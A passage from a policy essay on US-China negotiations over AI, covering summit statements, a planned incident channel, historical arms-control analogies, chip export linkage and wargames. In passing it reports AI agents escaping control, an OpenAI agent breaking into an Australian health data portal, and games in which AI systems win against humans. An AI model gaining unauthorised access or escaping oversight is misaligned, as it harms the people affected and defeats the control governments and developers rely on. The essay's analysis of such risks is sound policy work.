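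He therefore recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation works out what conditions must be met before AI development can safely continue. If the parties can't agree on its proposals by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider that was suddenly catching up. MIRI's 12-month notice period is instead meant to give the remaining members time to disarm the one that leaves.

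A fixed-term agreement is easier to sign than MIRI's open-ended ban, because a sceptical government knows how long it will be bound. But a state that wanted to race again could stall by rejecting every proposed condition, prepare its data centres for the expiry date and let the agreement lapse. Finke recognises that developers might use the last years to prepare for its expiry.

Drafters could weaken the incentive to stall by changing what happens when talks fail. After five years without agreement, the training limit could rise by a set factor, say three, while declarations and inspections continued. A government that stalled would then gain a somewhat higher limit instead of an open race, and the others could still see what it was doing. The factor could be small because better algorithms would already allow developers to do more within the original limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples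 each year, as assumed earlier, a training run at that limit would after five years match one that uses 243 times as much compute today.

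## How negotiators have kept AI and arms talks credible

The United States and China have agreed on far less than any of the published drafts would require. Since 2024 they have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a spoken understanding about military AI. Both governments can keep these small promises, but they do little to slow AI development or make it safer.

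### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only round under Biden took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

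In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the American security think tank CNAS.

Trump and Xi discussed AI only briefly when they met in South Korea in October 2025. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start government talks on it (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent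 and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it.

During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later, the United States and China agreed to establish an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promised an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", with another round by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same terms, but the Chinese wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "super intelligence". CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

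In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on more than that. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

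In the same interview, Bessent gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A warship that shoots down incoming missiles automatically might violate the broad version but not the narrow one. Without a written text, either government could later accuse the other of breaking whichever version suited it. One agreed sentence in both countries' statements, as in Lima, would remove much of that risk.

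United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. The military talks have been more active. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group discussed unsafe encounters between their forces in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The promised memorandum was progressing slowly amid differing views within the American administration. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

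### What the incident channel still has to settle

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also asked who would be at each end.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN story about a near miss in the spring of 2026. According to the story, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was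 not aware of the case. Huxiu suggests that the story prompted the channel, since talks opened two days after it appeared, but neither government has said so.

An incident channel might not have helped with the ship, because an American commander would be unlikely to warn Beijing before a secret boarding. It would be more useful after an accident, when the government whose system caused the harm could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack.

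Experts disagree about what should trigger a call. In another VOA report, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested including any case where an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

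Triolo's threshold could produce too many calls. Huxiu cites a British organisation that recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If a third of those crossed the Pacific, officials would receive three or four alerts a day and might soon stop treating them as urgent. A more practical rule would reserve immediate calls for serious harm and report the other cases in a monthly summary.

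Triolo also thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, calls for rules on how quickly to give notice, what information to share, and what happens when a government doesn't comply. Penalties could easily backfire, because a company may take weeks to notice that an AI agent has escaped, and its government would then look as if it had hidden the incident. It would be fairer to set the deadline from when the government learns of the incident and to require only an explanation if notice is late.

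A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff could probably keep talking through such a dispute more easily than ministers, since their calls would carry less political meaning. They would still need a quick way to reach their leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings recommends.

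### Are such small terms enough?

Neither the US nor China has offered to slow AI development. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI.

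Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought the summit Trump hosted might be remembered as "a fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. That would go further than exchanging practices but would not cap training runs.

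The R Street Institute prefers talks without binding commitments. It values the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow because it kept adversaries in contact during crises, and it would accept voluntary norms on AI. But it objects to putting Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge, because it thinks the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety and might sign a formal framework just to show a result from a summit. Nothing agreed in 2026 has gone that far. Written, non-binding statements would fit R Street's advice and be safer than further spoken understandings.

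McGuire is probably right about what the two leaders would accept today. Prescott could also be right about the danger, since an alert that an AI system has escaped does nothing to bring it back. One advantage of the open refusal to slow down is that neither government can accuse the other of breaking a promise to do so, but the refusal also gives each less reason to restrain its own companies.

The current terms will be more valuable if officials use them to prepare for stronger ones. Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. He would keep details such as the prompts testers use to extract sensitive data secret. CNAS wants military officers to work through specific cases, such as a collision between the two countries' autonomous ships. Discussing both subjects would give the two governments practice in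 defining terms and sharing facts without exposing their best models.

### Scientists before diplomats: Geneva, 1958

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. In the spring of 1958 Dwight Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study this question before governments decided anything else. Nikita Khrushchev had wanted a commitment to stop testing first, but he agreed.

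Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to compare ways of detecting explosions by sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and ground tremors. Their joint report recommended about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. They thought this network, combined with inspections of suspicious events, could be used to monitor a ban on explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations began, and talks on a ban opened on 31 October.

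The experts had reached this agreement by leaving out the most political questions, such as how many inspections each country would have to accept. Their scientific evidence was also thin, because much of what they knew about underground explosions came from a single American test. More tests that October showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the United States presented the new data in January 1959, Soviet negotiators saw it as an attempt to back out of the experts' agreement. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

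A joint AI conference could take up a similarly narrow question, such as how often network taps misclassify ordinary use of chips as training. American and Chinese engineers would test the same devices and publish their error rates. They should also agree in advance to repeat the tests every year, so that neither government could treat worse results as a betrayal. Both delegations would need the same mix of technical and diplomatic expertise. In 1958, the Soviet team included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the Western scientists had little political guidance, and the delegations at the AI talks of 2024 were mismatched in the same way.

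### A single text: Camp David, 1978

A mediator can write a draft that belongs to neither side, so that neither government has to present its own draft for the other to reject. US President Jimmy Carter did this in September 1978, when he hosted Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David.

After some angry meetings in the first few days, Carter largely kept the two leaders apart. His team wrote a draft and asked each side what was wrong with it, without asking either to accept it. The team then rewrote it and asked again. By the usual count, they produced 23 drafts in 13 days. Neither leader had to concede anything to the other along the way, and each had to accept or reject the deal only at the end, when he could see everything he would gain.

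Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Egypt got the Sinai peninsula back, and Israel got limits on the forces Egypt could keep there. The part of the deal about the Palestinians failed. Carter believed Begin had promised to stop building settlements for as long as the talks on Palestinian self-rule lasted, while Begin insisted he had promised only three months. Their dispute was about a spoken understanding, like the one from Shenzhen.

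Suppose Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, offered to draft the definition of an AI incident. Each government could then object to the draft without rejecting a proposal from the other. The first version might cover any AI system from one country that enters the other's computer networks without permission. Washington could object that this included deliberate spying, which it would never report. Beijing could object that it might have to reveal which Chinese networks were vulnerable. The next version might cover only unintended actions that caused serious harm, and let the victim keep the technical details to itself.

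The United States backed the peace Carter brokered with billions of dollars in aid to Egypt and Israel. Singapore could not do the same, because no outside mediator has that much to offer the two leading AI powers. The method is therefore better suited to settling definitions and procedures than to deciding how many chips each side gives up.

### Talks outside government

Unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2, brings together scholars, retired officers and other experts who can explore an idea without committing their governments. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues, who work on the Chinese side of the project. The rounds continued through the two years after Geneva when the US and Chinese governments held no AI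 talks of their own.

The project's clearest result so far is its work on vocabulary. The two institutions have each published three reports on AI terms. The work is slow, but American and Chinese officials cannot agree to report a "loss of control" if they mean different things by it. Xiao worries that a government could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack, and shared definitions would make that less likely.

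Sun, another of the Chinese experts, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests using unofficial talks to extend the Lima statement. Participants could consider which other strategic weapons should stay under human control, or divide a nuclear decision into steps and identify what AI might get wrong at each. Governments can ignore ideas from such talks, or adopt them later without admitting where they came from.

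It is hard to know how much these talks have achieved. Experts had discussed AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi met in Lima, but officials also spent a year negotiating the sentence the two leaders agreed on there. Xiao and Sun have reason to value their own project. Participants may also misjudge what their governments would accept, especially Americans from the party out of power.

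### How chip controls get into the talks

Linkage means that progress on one subject depends on another. It can get a reluctant government to negotiate, but it also lets any other quarrel between the parties disrupt a useful agreement. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan, a separate issue.

The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 faced a similar danger. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in foreign data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump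 as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States was also due to expire later that month.

The meeting went ahead, and chips did not appear in the Chinese account of it. Huxiu reported that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept export controls off the agenda in September too. China joined that first AI dialogue even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. So the two governments have so far kept the subjects apart in practice.

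They have made this harder by placing the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations. Suppose the AI talks had a 20 percent chance of collapsing over the next year for reasons of their own, and the trade talks independently had a 30 percent chance. If a collapse in trade also ended the AI talks, their chance of surviving the year would fall from 80 percent to

*0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent.*

The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the AI dialogue would be safer with its own officials and calendar. The incident channel needs this separation most, because governments are most likely to need it when relations are bad.

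Linkage can also weaken controls that a government considers necessary for its security. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before arriving. Singer opposes a deliberate trade of "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. His objection is right for the incident channel, since both countries gain from it and neither should need a concession to agree. But Beijing would give up far more by accepting a binding limit on training, and would probably demand something in return.

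### What the UN adds for other countries

These talks also affect countries that are not part of them. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in 2026, but an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not entitle Australia to a warning. The chip rule of 16 November also affects companies in Brazil and Malaysia, whose governments did not take part in the Shenzhen talks.

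In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that give such countries a larger role. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. No more than two may come from one country. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. Its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

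Neither body can set limits or inspect anyone, and both cover only non-military AI. They are useful mainly because a government such as Kenya's can get an assessment of AI risks that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote. The panel could also help other states judge claims that some country's AI project threatens the world. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it may well dismiss findings it dislikes.

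China and the Netherlands also supported a UN role in military AI, in a joint statement reported by the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad. The Dutch foreign minister said his country decides its own export controls, and he opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Because chip factories depend on Dutch machines, an AI agreement that relied on tracking chips would also need the Netherlands' consent.

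### What negotiation games can and cannot show

The AI Futures Project runs role-playing exercises on how governments might handle superintelligence. In one, the player leading the United States was competent and very worried about AI and organised an international pause. The human players won easily. China accepted almost any deal that gave it a share of the future and could not even persuade Brazil to support a counterproposal.

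In another exercise, China was instead the competent and worried player. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and the AI systems won easily. China put all its effort into closing the gap in computing power but had nothing to offer an American government that wanted to keep racing. Conventional missiles destroyed data centres during the game, which made Taiwan's monthly chip production far more important because each new shipment was a larger share of the remaining chips. Kokotajlo thought afterwards that China could have pushed for a deal earlier and harder.

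Participants are not allowed to identify the other players, so outsiders cannot judge how well the players understood Chinese or American politics. The roles also largely determine the results, since a game that gives the stronger country a leader who wants a pause will probably end in a pause. The more useful finding is that the weaker power had little leverage late in the race, which supports starting talks early.

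Another game, Intelligence Rising, has a longer record. Its organisers reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. The players, who included officials, company staff and researchers, often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

Even repeated games prove little about real governments. If an agreement held in seven out of ten sessions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, even if the players behaved exactly like the leaders they represented. Games are more useful for finding faults in a draft. A team playing Beijing under the MIRI agreement might discover within an hour that it could veto every inspection of its own data centres, and the drafters could then fix the clause.

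### From a crisis to a deal

Some AI policy analysts expect serious negotiations to begin in an emergency, when leaders become convinced that superintelligence is close. Those leaders would have no time for a normal treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to enter into force. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had 13 days.

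The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis dealt only with the immediate danger. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on departing ships to let American forces count them from planes and ships. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban that August.

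An AI deal could develop in similar phases:

1. **Preparation.** Before any crisis, officials draft short texts, learn whom to call in the other capital and list the largest data centres.
2. **Emergency.** Over days or weeks, each leader decides what to seek and gets the country's AI companies to stop their largest training runs.
3. **Interim deal.** For some months, both sides rely on satellites, export records, spies and inspectors, which already exist.
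4. **Fuller agreement.** Governments use the time to build better monitoring, and tighten or extend the limits as it becomes available.

An interim deal would miss some cheating, such as a training run on a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips. But a known site with 100,000 chips could do a hundred times as much computing, and inspectors could confirm that it had stopped training. If leaders waited for monitors that could also find the small cluster, the large site might keep training for another year or two.

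Haste would also create a serious risk. A frightening AI incident could arouse public opinion in the way Lebow described, and a leader who believed only days were left might demand that the other side comply within 48 hours. An interim deal would look less like an ultimatum if both countries stopped their training runs at the same hour. The deal could also expire after 90 days unless both renewed it, and state that declining to renew is not a breach.
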